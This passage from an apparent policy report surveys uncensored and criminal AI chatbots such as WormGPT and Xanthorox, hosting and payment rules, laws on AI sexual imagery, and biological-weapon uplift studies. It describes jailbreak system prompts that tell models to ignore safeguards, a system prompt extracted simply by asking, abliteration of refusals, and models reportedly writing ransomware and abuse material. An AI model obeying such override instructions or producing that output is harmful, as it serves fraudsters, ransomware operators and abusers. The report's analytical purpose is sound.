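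Fear of prosecution better explains the list of banned uses. Police take every crime on it seriously, and Morais had been careless enough about his identity that a journalist could find him through an old username. The bans on ransomware and fraud also risked driving away paying customers. Still, a man who mainly feared the police probably would not have given an interview under his own name and called himself "an open book".

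There is more direct evidence that Morais was worried about publicity. He said the plan was to have WormGPT "marked as an uncensored AI, not blackhat" ("blackhat" means criminal hacking). WormGPT's Telegram channel had drawn the same distinction about a week earlier in a complaint about the press. Somebody had also deleted the original HackForums advertisement. The new one promised a ChatGPT alternative "Without Limits", although the service had a growing list of limits. Its sellers told Krebs about these prohibitions but promoted undetectable malware to forum members.

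But the developers announced restrictions to their customers as well as to journalists. Morais also admitted that the block on fraudulent email only half worked. If he had invented the rule to impress a reporter, he probably would have described one that worked better.

Morais probably wanted less attention from the press and the police. That would explain why he banned ransomware and fraud even though he had commercial reasons to allow them. It is much harder to tell why he banned murder, kidnapping and child sexual abuse material. Few people buy a hacking tool for those purposes, so the bans would have lost him almost no sales, whether he acted out of disgust, fear or concern for his image.

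Morais may not have chosen the list. He told Krebs that he had done only 30 to 35 percent of the work on WormGPT. In July, Last told a forum user that the developer was thinking of buying the whole project, and Outpost24's *Dark AI tools* concludes from this that Last was just the seller.

### Xanthorox's rules against harming companies

The anonymous creator of Xanthorox, another chatbot marketed for cybercrime, announced it in October 2024 and changed his story several times. Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here* reports that in March 2025 he described his work as educational. In April he said the media attention frightened him and that Xanthorox was only a "proof of concept". Soon afterwards he was boasting about the publicity and selling subscriptions, and he had sold at least 13 by the time the article appeared. His new online shop offered a private "Evil AI".

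He had also demonstrated Xanthorox by asking it how to build a nuclear weapon in a basement and how to rape a woman and kill her family. Neither answer would be much use to a fraudster, and he seems to have chosen shocking subjects to prove that his product would answer anything, including questions about murder, a subject Morais said he had banned.

In May 2025, Xanthorox's home page advertised ransomware as able to get past every antivirus program, according to *Xanthorox, the AI that promotes itself as an easy resource* (Xart, 2025). But its terms of service, later quoted in *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox* (Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo), cite "prevailing laws and regulations" and restrict content that could unlawfully harm "any company or organization". Xanthorox's creator also warned that he would close the account of anyone who made phishing sites, which trick people into giving up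 passwords, or copied a bank's website.

The quoted terms protect companies but do not mention children or any other individual victims. In practice, they give even companies little protection. Xanthorox wrote malicious code when the researchers asked for it, and its creator sold a companion tool for turning a request for ransomware into a finished program. The researchers also obtained the model's standing instructions by asking for them, and these told it to disregard every guideline and moral constraint. The researchers did not test the ban on phishing, since the creator had threatened to close accounts that broke it.

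The creator may have had another reason for these rules. He claimed to run his own model on his own servers, but Google investigated and confirmed that Xanthorox was using Google's models in violation of its policies. Sancho and colleagues point out that a seller who secretly depends on a large company has to be careful about what customers do, because the company may notice and cut him off. They use this to explain why Xanthorox could not browse the internet. It could also explain a ban on copying banks' websites, since such requests are easy to notice. If so, the creator based the rule more on what Google was likely to detect than on the law or his conscience.

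### Sellers who name no limit

Later products sold under the WormGPT name did not keep the original's restrictions. In *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, Ciancaglini and Sancho found many unrelated sellers using the name because it was famous. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) reports that the modern versions share no code with the original. Two of them run on xAI's Grok and Mistral's Mixtral, according to TechRepublic's *Two WormGPT Clones That Use Grok and Mixtral Found in Underground Forum* (2025). The seller of the Grok version gave the model standing instructions to ignore its safeguards.

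In 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined another version, WormGPT 4, which its sellers advertised as "an AI without boundaries". When the researchers asked for ransomware, the service produced a working program. It also wrote a ransom note with a price that doubled after 72 hours. Ransomware had been on Morais's list of banned subjects two years earlier. Unit 42 mentions no prohibitions for WormGPT 4 or for KawaiiGPT, a free tool that wrote a phishing email and a ransom note.

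Newer sellers make the absence of rules their main selling point. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* describes Kriminal, whose operators advertise "No filters, no guardrails" and claim that it answers 99% of questions. Cyber Security News' *New MessiahGPT AI Model Fueling Automated Ransomware and Phishing Attacks* reports that the operators of MessiahGPT, a rival, claim their model has no internal restrictions on illegal or harmful requests.

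A seller could advertise an AI without limits and still quietly block requests for sexual material about children. Security researchers might not notice, because they mostly ask criminal chatbots for the malware and phishing emails that worry their clients, and the law discourages them from asking for sexual material about children.

At least one seller of uncensored AI apparently does not block sexual content involving children. The security company Resecurity identified DIG AI, an assistant on the dark web, in September 2025. In Help Net Security's *DIG AI* (2025), the company says that the tool had already become popular with organised criminals. Dataconomy, citing Resecurity, reports that criminals can use it to create child sexual abuse material and to get instructions for making explosives. The creator may have wanted to allow abuse material or may never have added a block.

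A seller of erotic role-play has more reason to state such a rule, because customers are far more likely to test it. Muah.AI, which runs on two Dolphin models and has more than 14,000 active users, forbids users from uploading role-play prompts about child sexual abuse. Lin and colleagues found that Muah.AI had begun to remove these prompts, but that some users were writing new ones that implied the same content.

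Some criminal chatbots may have been little more than advertisements. The seller of one called DarkBERT offered it alongside several similar products in a single post that disappeared after a week, and Trend Micro's *Surging Hype* suggests it was a scam. The rules in such an advertisement are not evidence about the product, though they may show what the seller thought buyers wanted to read.

### Refusals that criminal sellers inherit

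Ciancaglini and Sancho found that sellers of AI to criminals usually rent a large company's model and use special instructions to get around its safeguards, rather than offering an uncensored open-weight model. When the instructions fail, those safeguards block the customer's request. Sophos describes a forum user who could not get a demonstration of XXXGPT to write malware, although its seller advertised it as having "no censorship or restrictions".

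The administrator of XSS, a Russian-language crime forum, built a chatbot on ChatGPT for the forum's members. He banned questions about the weather, biology, economics and politics to keep members on the forum's subjects, but the chatbot refused to help with the forum's subjects too. One member who asked for a hacking tool got a short lecture on respecting other people's privacy and a recommendation to study ethical hacking.

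Suppliers can also cut these services off. ThreatDown found that Kriminal depended on xAI for most of its answers and on other ordinary businesses for web search, hosting and payments. Each supplier has staff who handle abuse reports but sees only its own part of the operation. A payment company, for example, sees a transfer but not what the customer bought.

### Rules on crime forums and drug markets

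Criminal markets had similar rules long before anyone sold AI on them. General crime forums and drug markets commonly ban child sexual abuse material. Silk Road, the first large online drug market, told its sellers not to list anything intended to harm or defraud people, such as stolen credit cards or contract killing. It separately banned anything related to paedophilia.

Forums have also banned goods that their own members wanted to sell. In May 2021, a ransomware attack shut down Colonial Pipeline, which supplies much of the fuel on the American east coast. Within about a week, the forums XSS and Exploit had both banned ransomware advertisements. The XSS administrator complained that ransomware had attracted too much publicity.

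| Who made the rules | What they banned | What they still sold or allowed |
|---|---|---|
| WormGPT's seller, 2023 | Murder, drug trafficking, kidnapping, child sexual abuse material, ransomware, financial crime | Other malware |
| Xanthorox's creator | Phishing sites, copied bank websites, unlawful harm to companies | Malicious code |
| Silk Road, 2011–2013 | Child sexual abuse material, stolen card details, counterfeit money, contract killing | Illegal drugs, forged documents |
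| XSS and Exploit, from May 2021 | Advertisements for ransomware | Other malware, access to hacked networks |

In each case, the people who set the rules kept selling something illegal or letting others sell it. The bans on ransomware most resemble WormGPT's because they came soon after bad publicity and still allowed sales of other malware. Some drug markets banned fentanyl, an opioid that kills in tiny doses, but continued to sell heroin. Their operators may have wanted fewer deaths, fewer police investigations or both.

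Avoiding the most notorious goods gives a forum only limited protection. After the 2021 bans, ransomware groups gathered on a new forum, RAMP, which the FBI seized in January 2026. The threat-intelligence company KELA reports that in March the FBI and Europol seized the public web address of LeakBase, a forum for stolen data.

Forum moderators also decide which AI services their members can advertise. Abnormal AI's *What Happened to WormGPT and What Are Cybercriminals Using Now?* reports that major cybercrime forums repeatedly removed advertisements for FraudGPT, a competitor of WormGPT, for violating forum policies. The seller moved to Telegram, where the rules were looser. The removals made FraudGPT harder to advertise but did not change what it would write.

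Moral conviction probably plays a larger part in the ban on child sexual abuse material than in the ban on ransomware. Prison researchers have long found that inmates despise people who abuse children more than almost any other offenders, and hackers and drug dealers may well feel the same. Sellers also have practical reasons for the ban, since the material brings extra police attention and would drive away many of their customers.

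But the ban covers only markets that mainly sell something else, so hackers and drug dealers can keep child sexual abuse imagery off their own sites without stopping the trade. *Commercial Dark Web URL Analysis*, by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes such imagery, reports that dedicated dark web sites offer it for sale. The IWF identified 705 dark web addresses distributing it in 2025, up from 531 the year before.

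## Hosting sites, payment companies and the law

Outsiders can impose limits on the makers of uncensored models, whether or not the makers agree. A hosting site can remove a model, a payment company can cut off a site's income, and a court can punish someone for what they made on their own computer.

### What Hugging Face forbids

Hugging Face has no general rule against uncensored models. Its content policy concerns what a model is for and what it produces. The version in force in August 2026 is dated April 10, 2025, according to *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a record from ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms. An extract in ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* lists "underage nudity or any sexual Content involving minors", sexual content made without explicit consent, terrorist content and content that glorifies violence. Another extract,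 in its *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, covers malicious code and anything designed to damage or break into computer systems.

Hugging Face gave its reasons in *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023). It called consent a core value, covering both what users see and how other people depict them. It also wanted users to settle disputes with a model's maker themselves, and promised to intervene only when necessary. That may work for an argument over a biased dataset, but it works badly for a woman whose face is in a pornographic AI model, since she probably doesn't know the model exists.

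The rule on malicious code is harder to apply. An uncensored model will usually write malware on request, but so will some ordinary models, and applying the rule literally would remove much of the site's content. Stokel-Walker points out that removing a model's safeguards doesn't necessarily mean designing it for attacks, and Heretic's developer told him that abliteration merely "turns a model into an answering machine". Hugging Face seems to share Stokel-Walker's view, because it hosts thousands of abliterated models.

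That leaves the maker's stated purpose as the main test. The version of GLM-5.3 that Hugging Face took down in October 2026 had its purpose in its name. But Stokel-Walker found another maker's version of the same model still on the site, with a page calling it "built for offensive cybersecurity". Its maker claims to have tested it on ransomware and on keyloggers, which record what people type. If stated purpose is the test, Hugging Face should have removed that model too, though perhaps nobody had complained about it. The test also misses equally capable models with more neutral descriptions.

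A Hugging Face clause requires users, before uploading anything, to take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that the upload could generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. Abliteration raises that risk, so a strict moderator could use the clause against most uncensored models. However, ConductAtlas labels it as a duty on Australian users, and Australia's online-safety standards have specific rules for sites that distribute AI models. Hugging Face therefore probably wrote the clause to satisfy the Australian regulator rather than to take a position on abliteration.

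GitHub, the code-sharing site that hosts Heretic, also judges projects by their purpose. It bars any project that encourages or supports using AI to make child sexual abuse material, violent extremist propaganda or non-consensual sexual imagery. Moderators consider the context, including the project's configuration and marketing. A separate policy on children goes further than many countries' laws by forbidding sexualised depictions of minors in any form, including "textual fantasies, cartoons or drawings".

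### Tools that undress people in photographs

Hugging Face enforces its rule on consent poorly. Besides storing models, it hosts Spaces, demonstrations that let anyone use a model in a browser. In *Unmoderated by Design*, a study for the European non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) examined the most popular Spaces for 14 kinds of task. They had an AI model read the code of the Spaces that produce images or video. Only 3% of these checked the output, and none checked the request or the uploaded photograph.

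The researchers then asked nine leading image-editing models to undress a person in an AI-generated photograph. They used one request with no trick wording, and seven models complied. Gemini and ChatGPT refuse such requests, according to Stan (2026) in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*.

To find out what people ask for, Bouchaud and Semenzin set up their own image-editing Spaces, which saved each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests, 73% of them sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83%, or about 655, asked the tool to undress or sexualise the person in the photograph, and about 53 targeted a minor. Of all requests, 3.6% involved somebody recognisable. It is unclear how many of the other photographs showed real people.

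These shares may overstate how common such requests are. Gemini and ChatGPT will restore an old photograph but won't produce a nude, so people who want nudes have to look elsewhere. Users who got an error may also have reworded the request and tried again, and each version would have counted separately. But Bouchaud and Semenzin argue that the figures are a minimum, because they didn't advertise their Spaces for sexual content. Even a much lower share would mean that people regularly use Hugging Face's own servers to request things its policy forbids.

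### The GPT-4chan decision

Hugging Face had to decide what to do about a deliberately offensive model as early as 2022. The YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had made the model, GPT-4chan, by training an open model on posts from the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for racism. He then let bots post its output there. The bots posted about 15,000 times in one day, more than a tenth of the board's posts, according to *AI trained on 4chan*. Kilcher trained GPT-4chan to imitate hateful posts rather than to stop refusing, so it was not an uncensored model in the sense used here.

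At first Hugging Face left the download up and disabled only the widget that let visitors try the model on its page. The AI Incident Database quotes the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, as saying that Kilcher had clearly warned users about the model's problems and that it was useful to see what such training data did. The model had even beaten GPT-3 on a test of truthfulness. According to AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber's language model prank*, however, Delangue called the experiment with the bots "pretty bad and inappropriate" and said the company would probably have discouraged it.

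Critics thought disabling the widget was not enough. One proposed that researchers should have to describe their work and sign an agreement before getting the model. João Gui, a researcher at the AI company Cohere, argued that after more than a thousand downloads it was better to remove the weights completely. Hugging Face then blocked all downloads indefinitely, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4chan the worst AI ever*. But people had already downloaded the model many times and put copies elsewhere, so the block achieved little.

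### Why copies outlast a removal

Copying has since become routine. Triangle104, the redistributor that disappeared from Hugging Face after the 10a Labs census, had made 936 compressed copies. It chose many of the models by looking for words associated with uncensoring. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* gives no reason for the disappearance. Hugging Face may have closed the account, or the account's owner may have deleted it, so the disappearance doesn't show that the site has turned against uncensored models.

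10a Labs does not count how many copies of Triangle104's work survive elsewhere. Losing some of them would make little difference, because Triangle104 mostly repackaged other people's work and anyone can repackage the originals again.

To remove one model entirely, Hugging Face would have to find the original, every compressed copy on other accounts and every blend that contains it. This is hardest with models from popular makers, such as huihui-ai, whose models have more than nine copies each on average. Hugging Face does not control Ollama's separate library, and nobody can recall the files on private computers.

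Three redistributors' accounts made over half the copies, so Hugging Face would affect more models by closing those than by closing the accounts of hundreds of small producers. But the largest of the three has automated part of the process, so a successor would mainly need software and computing time.

Taking down the most visible copy of a model can still make casual misuse a little less convenient for people who would not go looking for another copy. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that a determined criminal could remove a model's safeguards without help, but that offering the result to everybody is different.

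### How payment companies changed Civitai

A payment company can't delete a model, but it can give a host a strong reason to do so. Civitai added filters to its own generator in 2023. In April 2025 it tightened its content rules, banning depictions of incest and self-harm, among other things. It told users that it had to work within limits set by card networks and payment processors, but its card processor still dropped it in May.

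That same week Civitai banned models and images that depict real people, whether or not they were pornographic. Civitai said it needed the change to continue talks with payment companies that specialise in risky businesses. It also cited new laws in the United States and Europe.

Civitai's own account is the main evidence of what the payment companies wanted, and it fits the card industry's existing rules. Since 2021 Mastercard has expected banks to make sure that adult sites document the age, identity and consent of the people shown. A site can't document the consent of an actress whose face a stranger copied from publicity photographs. Civitai had tolerated these models through more than a year of criticism and stopped allowing them in the week it lost card payments, which suggests that it wasn't just blaming the payment companies for an unpopular rule it wanted anyway.

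After the ban, more than 5,000 of the models reappeared on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Archivists had also built a separate website that matched each deleted model with its new copies and displayed sample images. Payment pressure had therefore pushed the models from one site to Hugging Face, where they broke a written rule against nonconsensual sexual content.

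Over a week after that report, in July 2025, the models were still up. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes one that was explicitly for making sexual content with the teenage-looking likeness of an actress. It had been on the site for almost five months, so Civitai's ban can't be why it was uploaded there. Hugging Face removed some, but not all, of the models that journalists reported.

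Card companies have less power over Hugging Face than over Civitai. Civitai sold image generation directly to the public, and many of its customers wanted adult pictures. Hugging Face gives uncensored models away and earns its money mostly from businesses with no interest in them. A payment company that wanted the models removed would have to threaten all of that business over a small part of what the site hosts.

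### Sexual images of children in American law

Under American federal law, a sexual image of a child may be illegal for different reasons, depending on how it was made. The legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn explains the rules in *The Legal & Technical Challenges of Computer-Generated CSAM*, an episode of the Stanford podcast Moderated Content. The main statute covers images of real children, "morphed" images that put an identifiable child's face on a sexual picture, and generated images that a viewer could not distinguish from real abuse.

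The ban on realistic generated images may be unconstitutional. In 2002, the Supreme Court struck down an earlier ban on images that merely appeared to show a minor, in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*. The government may prohibit real abuse images because making them involves a crime against a child, and the court held that making a wholly invented image does not. A year later, Congress passed a narrower ban, with wording borrowed from one justice's separate opinion. Pfefferkorn thinks the main reason nobody has challenged it is that, until recently, hardly anyone could make a convincing fake.

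Prosecutors can avoid that problem by charging obscenity, which the American constitution does not protect. A separate federal statute covers obscene depictions of children, including drawings and cartoons. Prosecutors must show that the work appeals to a shameful interest in sex, depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way and has no serious artistic, literary, political or scientific value. Most, but not all, sexual images of children would meet this test. Pfefferkorn gives the example of a generated image of older-looking teenagers whose conduct might be consensual as one that would not.

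In the best-known test of this law, federal prosecutors charged Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man, in 2024 with using Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model, to make obscene images of children and with sending some to a teenage boy. The judge dismissed the possession charge in 2025, relying on a 1969 Supreme Court ruling that people may keep obscene material in their homes. He let the production and distribution charges stand. The government appealed the dismissal.

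The main statute covers only images, but prosecutors can still use obscenity law against people who distribute written material. In 2021 a federal court in Texas sentenced Thomas Arthur to 40 years in prison for running a website of obscene stories and drawings about child sexual abuse. An appeals court later overturned one of the convictions and ordered a new sentence, but upheld the convictions based on the stories. The operator of a chatbot that writes such stories for customers might therefore risk prosecution, even if no picture or real child is involved.

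Pfefferkorn points out that a person with generated images often has real ones too, and prosecutors can prove possession of those much more easily. Many defendants also plead guilty, because juries dislike people who sexually exploit children. As a result, courts have had few chances to decide how far the law on generated images extends.

Federal law also requires hosting sites to report apparent child pornography when they learn of it, but not to search for it. The law is less clear about a model's maker. Somebody who trains a model on real abuse images has broken the law by possessing them. The statute does not mention models that can merely produce such images, so a prosecutor would normally need to show that the maker meant to help somebody commit a crime.

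A warning on a model's page could become evidence of what its maker knew. Some makers of adult image models tell users to explicitly exclude children, because the model may otherwise draw them by accident. Such a maker knows about the danger, but that doesn't amount to intent, and the warning also shows an attempt to prevent the crime.

### What the Take It Down Act requires

Federal law did little for adults depicted in fake nudes until May 2025, when President Trump signed the Take It Down Act. The Act makes it a crime to publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without their consent, including a realistic AI-generated image. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. The Act also punishes threats to publish such images.

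Someone who makes a fake nude with an uncensored image model at home commits an offence under the Act only if they share the image or threaten to. The Act does not cover written descriptions, or drawings that nobody would mistake for a photograph.

Since May 2026 the Act has also required sites built around users' uploads to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, can take action against sites that do not comply.

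This duty suits a social network much better than a site that hosts models. A file of weights for drawing one actress is not itself an intimate image, even if its purpose is obvious. She could demand the removal of the sample pictures on the model's page, but the model would probably stay up unless the host enforced its own rules. The Act does not cover the model's maker either, unless the maker also publishes such pictures.

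### Britain's offence for AI tools

The United Kingdom goes further by targeting the tool. The government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, includes an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to produce sexual images of children. Prosecutors would not need to find any images made with the tool. The maximum sentence is five years.

The offence depends on what somebody made or adapted the tool for. A model fine-tuned on abuse images would clearly qualify. An ordinary abliterated model probably would not, even if it answered requests for such material, because its maker removed refusals on every subject. It is harder to say whether the offence covers an adult image model whose maker knows that some users want it for drawing children and trains it further in a way that helps them. A text model also seems to fall outside the offence, which concerns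 images.

Makers and users can commit the offence just by possessing the tool. A hosting site that knowingly kept one available could count as supplying it. The same wording would have put safety researchers at legal risk, so in November 2025 the government proposed letting approved developers and child-protection organisations test models for this ability. That would ease one of the legal obstacles to measuring what altered models still refuse.

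British law already treated a generated child abuse image that looks like a photograph much as it treats a real one, and possessing a pornographic drawing of a child can be a separate offence. Possessing a written guide to abusing children is also illegal. In October 2024 a court in Bolton sentenced Hugh Nelson to 18 years for offences that included turning ordinary photographs of real children into abuse images with a 3D design program that had AI features. He had sold some of the images to people who supplied the photographs.

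The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create an intimate image of an adult without their consent. Unlike the American Act, it covers a fake nude that its maker never shares.

### European rules on nudifiers

The European Union has one rule for people who share fake sexual images and another for the AI that makes them. A 2024 directive on violence against women gives member states until June 2027 to make it a crime to produce a sexual fake of someone and then publish it without consent. Like the American Act, it concerns publication and does not mention model makers.

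In June 2026 the European Parliament approved a ban on "nudifiers" as an amendment to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. According to Bouchaud and Semenzin, the ban covers AI systems designed to make non-consensual intimate content or child sexual abuse material, and systems without reasonable safeguards against making it. The ban was due to take effect on December 2, 2026. When their study appeared in July, the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, had not yet formally adopted it.

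The European rule's requirement for reasonable safeguards could matter a great deal to makers of uncensored models. The British offence depends on what the maker designed a tool to do, but a general image editor could break the European rule because it lacked a filter. Most of the Spaces in the AI Forensics study would have trouble meeting that standard, and so might an image generator whose maker had removed its refusals.

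The AI Act's ban may cover Hugging Face Spaces, although Stan reports an argument that it will miss its target because the tools sit on Hugging Face rather than in apps. The Act distinguishes a model from a system, which adds parts such as a user interface. A Space has an interface and runs in a browser, so it looks like a system even if nobody calls it an app. A bare file of weights looks more like a model, so its maker has a better argument for being outside the ban. An open-source licence does not exempt anything from the Act's list of forbidden practices.

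Hugging Face's own responsibility is also debatable. Under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, a host is generally not liable for users' uploads until it knows they are illegal, and then it must act quickly. Hugging Face can hardly claim not to know about nudifiers in general, since AI Forensics sent it the findings before publishing them. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the matter in July 2026 to the European Commission, the French media regulator Arcom, and Pharos, the French police service for reporting illegal content. A referral asks those bodies to investigate and does not establish that the company broke the law.

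| Rule | User who makes the image | Hosting site | Maker of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| US law on child sexual imagery | Covered, though courts may protect private possession of wholly generated images | Must report apparent cases it learns of | Covered for possessing real abuse images or intentionally helping a crime |
| Take It Down Act | Covered on publishing or threatening to publish | Must remove images on a valid request | Not covered for the model itself |
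| UK offence on AI tools | Covered for possessing the tool | Possibly covered if it knowingly supplies the tool | Covered if they designed or adapted it for this use |
| EU directive of 2024 | Covered on publishing | Not its target | Not its target |
| EU ban on nudifiers | Covered for non-consensual images of real people | Uncertain, but Spaces are more exposed than downloads | Covered if the release counts as an AI system |

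The table shows why publishing an uncensored image model carries little legal risk in the United States and more in Europe. No prosecutor appears to have charged anyone simply for publishing the weights of a general-purpose uncensored model. Anderegg and Nelson faced charges over images they had made themselves.

### Weapons, drugs and hacking

The law restricts dangerous instructions much less. Americans can generally own instructions for making a bomb, a drug or a computer virus. Federal law forbids teaching somebody to make explosives or weapons of mass destruction only if the teacher intends the information to help with a violent federal crime or knows that the learner plans one. The maker of an uncensored model rarely knows what a particular user is planning.

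For drugs and hacking, prosecutors mostly rely on the general laws against conspiracy and aiding a crime. These usually require an intention to help, and courts are reluctant to infer that intention from offering a service anyone can use. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that Twitter had aided an Islamic State attack by letting the group's supporters use its site as everyone else did. This was a civil case about a social network, but the maker of an uncensored model would surely cite it.

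A publisher who intends criminals to use its work is in a weaker legal position. In the 1990s a hired killer murdered three people after reading *Hit Man*, a manual on contract killing from Paladin Press. When the victims' families sued, Paladin conceded for the purposes of the case that it had intended criminals to use the book. In 1997 a federal appeals court ruled that freedom of speech did not prevent the claim. By the same reasoning, WormGPT's openly criminal advertisement could have been stronger evidence against its seller than anything the chatbot wrote.

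Some countries punish people earlier, for possessing or creating dangerous material. In Britain it can be a crime to possess, without a reasonable excuse, information likely to be useful to a terrorist, even if prosecutors don't prove a plot. Japan bans creating malware for use on other people's computers, and in 2024 a court there convicted Ryuki Hayashi of making it with the help of generative AI and gave him a suspended sentence.

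These laws still allow a defence based on purpose. A chemist may have a good reason to own a text on explosives, and a security tester may write malware to check a client's network. Someone with photographs of real child abuse has almost no such defence, because prosecutors generally need to prove only that the person knowingly possessed them. A vendor can therefore sell answers about hacking to customers who need them for lawful work, but has no comparable lawful market for sexual images of real children.

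## Harms on which makers disagree

Most makers and vendors who have published a position forbid sexual content involving children. On other harms they disagree or have published nothing. The table below compares ten of them. A "chosen block" may be only a written rule, and "imposed" means an outsider, such as a payment company, pressured the maker to adopt the block.

| Maker or vendor | Sexual content involving children | Sexual images of real people | Suicide and self-harm | Mass-casualty weapons | Hacking | Hateful or political speech |
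|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nous Research | Chosen block | Not stated | Chosen block | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| drowzeys | Chosen block | Not stated | Chosen block on promoting it | Allowed (dangerous recipes) | Not stated | Not stated |
| VECTORVV1 | Chosen block | Chosen block | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| WhiteRabbitNeo | Chosen block | Not stated | Not stated | Chosen block on military use | Allowed | Chosen block on some discrimination |
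| huihui-ai | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Venice | Chosen block, probably | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Allowed |
| Abliteration | Blocked, source unclear | Not stated | Blocked, source unclear | Not stated | Allowed | Not stated |
| AI Horde | Chosen block | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
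| Civitai | Chosen block | Imposed | Imposed | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| WormGPT's seller, 2023 | Chosen block, by his account | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Chosen block on ransomware, other malware allowed | Not stated |

Many makers of uncensored models have published no position at all, so these ten are not typical. Even among these ten, 38 of the 60 cells are "not stated". Some of those are unsurprising, since Nous Research and huihui-ai are known for text models and have little reason to mention sexual images. Nous very probably rewards answers about weapons and hacking, but it has not said so. Venice promises uncensored answers but also claims to have safeguards against illegal activity, so the table counts only speech as allowed for Venice. The table leaves out Hugging Face's rules, which apply to everyone who uploads there.

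### Weapons that could kill thousands of people

Large labs count biological and chemical weapons among the worst things a model could help with. According to *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of biological refusals, most leading companies now check their models for this danger, and OpenAI classes GPT-5.5 as highly capable in biology and chemistry. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) reports Meta's claim that its Muse Spark model refuses 98% of requests about bioweapons. Yet Teknium and colleagues left such weapons out of the three categories in which Hermes 4 earns points for refusing, and do not explain why.

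People who want models to answer such questions usually argue that textbooks and journals already describe how to grow cells and work with viruses. They say anyone skilled enough to use that knowledge could find it without AI, so a refusal mainly inconveniences students.

A large experiment in the summer of 2025 seemed to support this argument. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to teach themselves the skills needed to produce a virus, using a harmless one. All of them had the internet, and 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Four of those 77 completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the other 76. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

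The AI group did get further through most of the tasks. Hong and colleagues later pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62. The experiment was therefore too small to rule out a substantial benefit.

A later analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), suggests that bad advice held the AI group back. It drew on the group's conversations and lab notebooks. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and the right method before doing any work by hand. Of the 60 who got as far as requesting materials, only 29 made both choices correctly. Of those 29, 12 (41%) then succeeded in the lab, although people who chose well may also have been more careful workers. The 2025 models made several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make.

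Models were already more useful for work done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Jia, Bostock and Mak of SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, also doubt that inexperience offers much protection. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), they argue that the simplest ways of misusing biology need only basic lab skills.

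*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews how far such tests are from estimating real danger. A novice who passes one would still have to obtain the materials for a weapon, avoid attention and want to kill a great many people. The experiments also cover only biology, so they can't show how much a model would help someone build a chemical or nuclear weapon.

Still, the argument that the information is public has weakened since 2025, because a model, unlike a library, can answer follow-up questions and help work out why an experiment failed. In the 2025 trial, 60% of the participants with access to AI uploaded images for the models to analyse.

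Uncensored models will probably get the same improvements after a delay. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an estimate that open models are six months to a year behind the best closed ones. When OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b in 2025, it scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. Abliteration reduces refusals on this subject too. Orr's altered models answered nearly every request in a test that included biological and chemical weapons.

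An opponent of a block could reply that it wouldn't last, because anyone able to build such a weapon could find someone to remove the block. The UK's AI Security Institute tried leaving dangerous material out of the training data of open models that work with proteins. The institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that this removed the targeted ability and left others largely intact, but that further training might restore that ability.

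A closed lab has more ways to prevent harm when its model fails to refuse a request. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version of the model rarely refused requests in one test of biological misuse with OpenAI's surrounding filters switched off. OpenAI corrected the problem before release, and the filters would have stopped the requests anyway. A company can also cut off a customer. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026), Anthropic did this to scientists whose use of Claude could have supported weapons development.

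The maker of a downloadable model can do none of this after release, so *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes judging open models by what a well-funded user could get out of them with further training. An open model would then count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one.

Nous's three exceptions leave out mass-casualty weapons, which is the hardest of their omissions to defend. Few lawful users need help with such weapons, and one successful attack could kill far more people than any fraud or computer virus is likely to. A block would be worth having even if it stopped only careless or half-committed people.

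### Refusals of harmless biology

A maker who wanted to block biological weapons would have to decide which biology is dangerous, and the large labs disagree widely about this. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 models on 141 requests for help designing and analysing proteins. It is unrelated to the Nous Research test of the same name.

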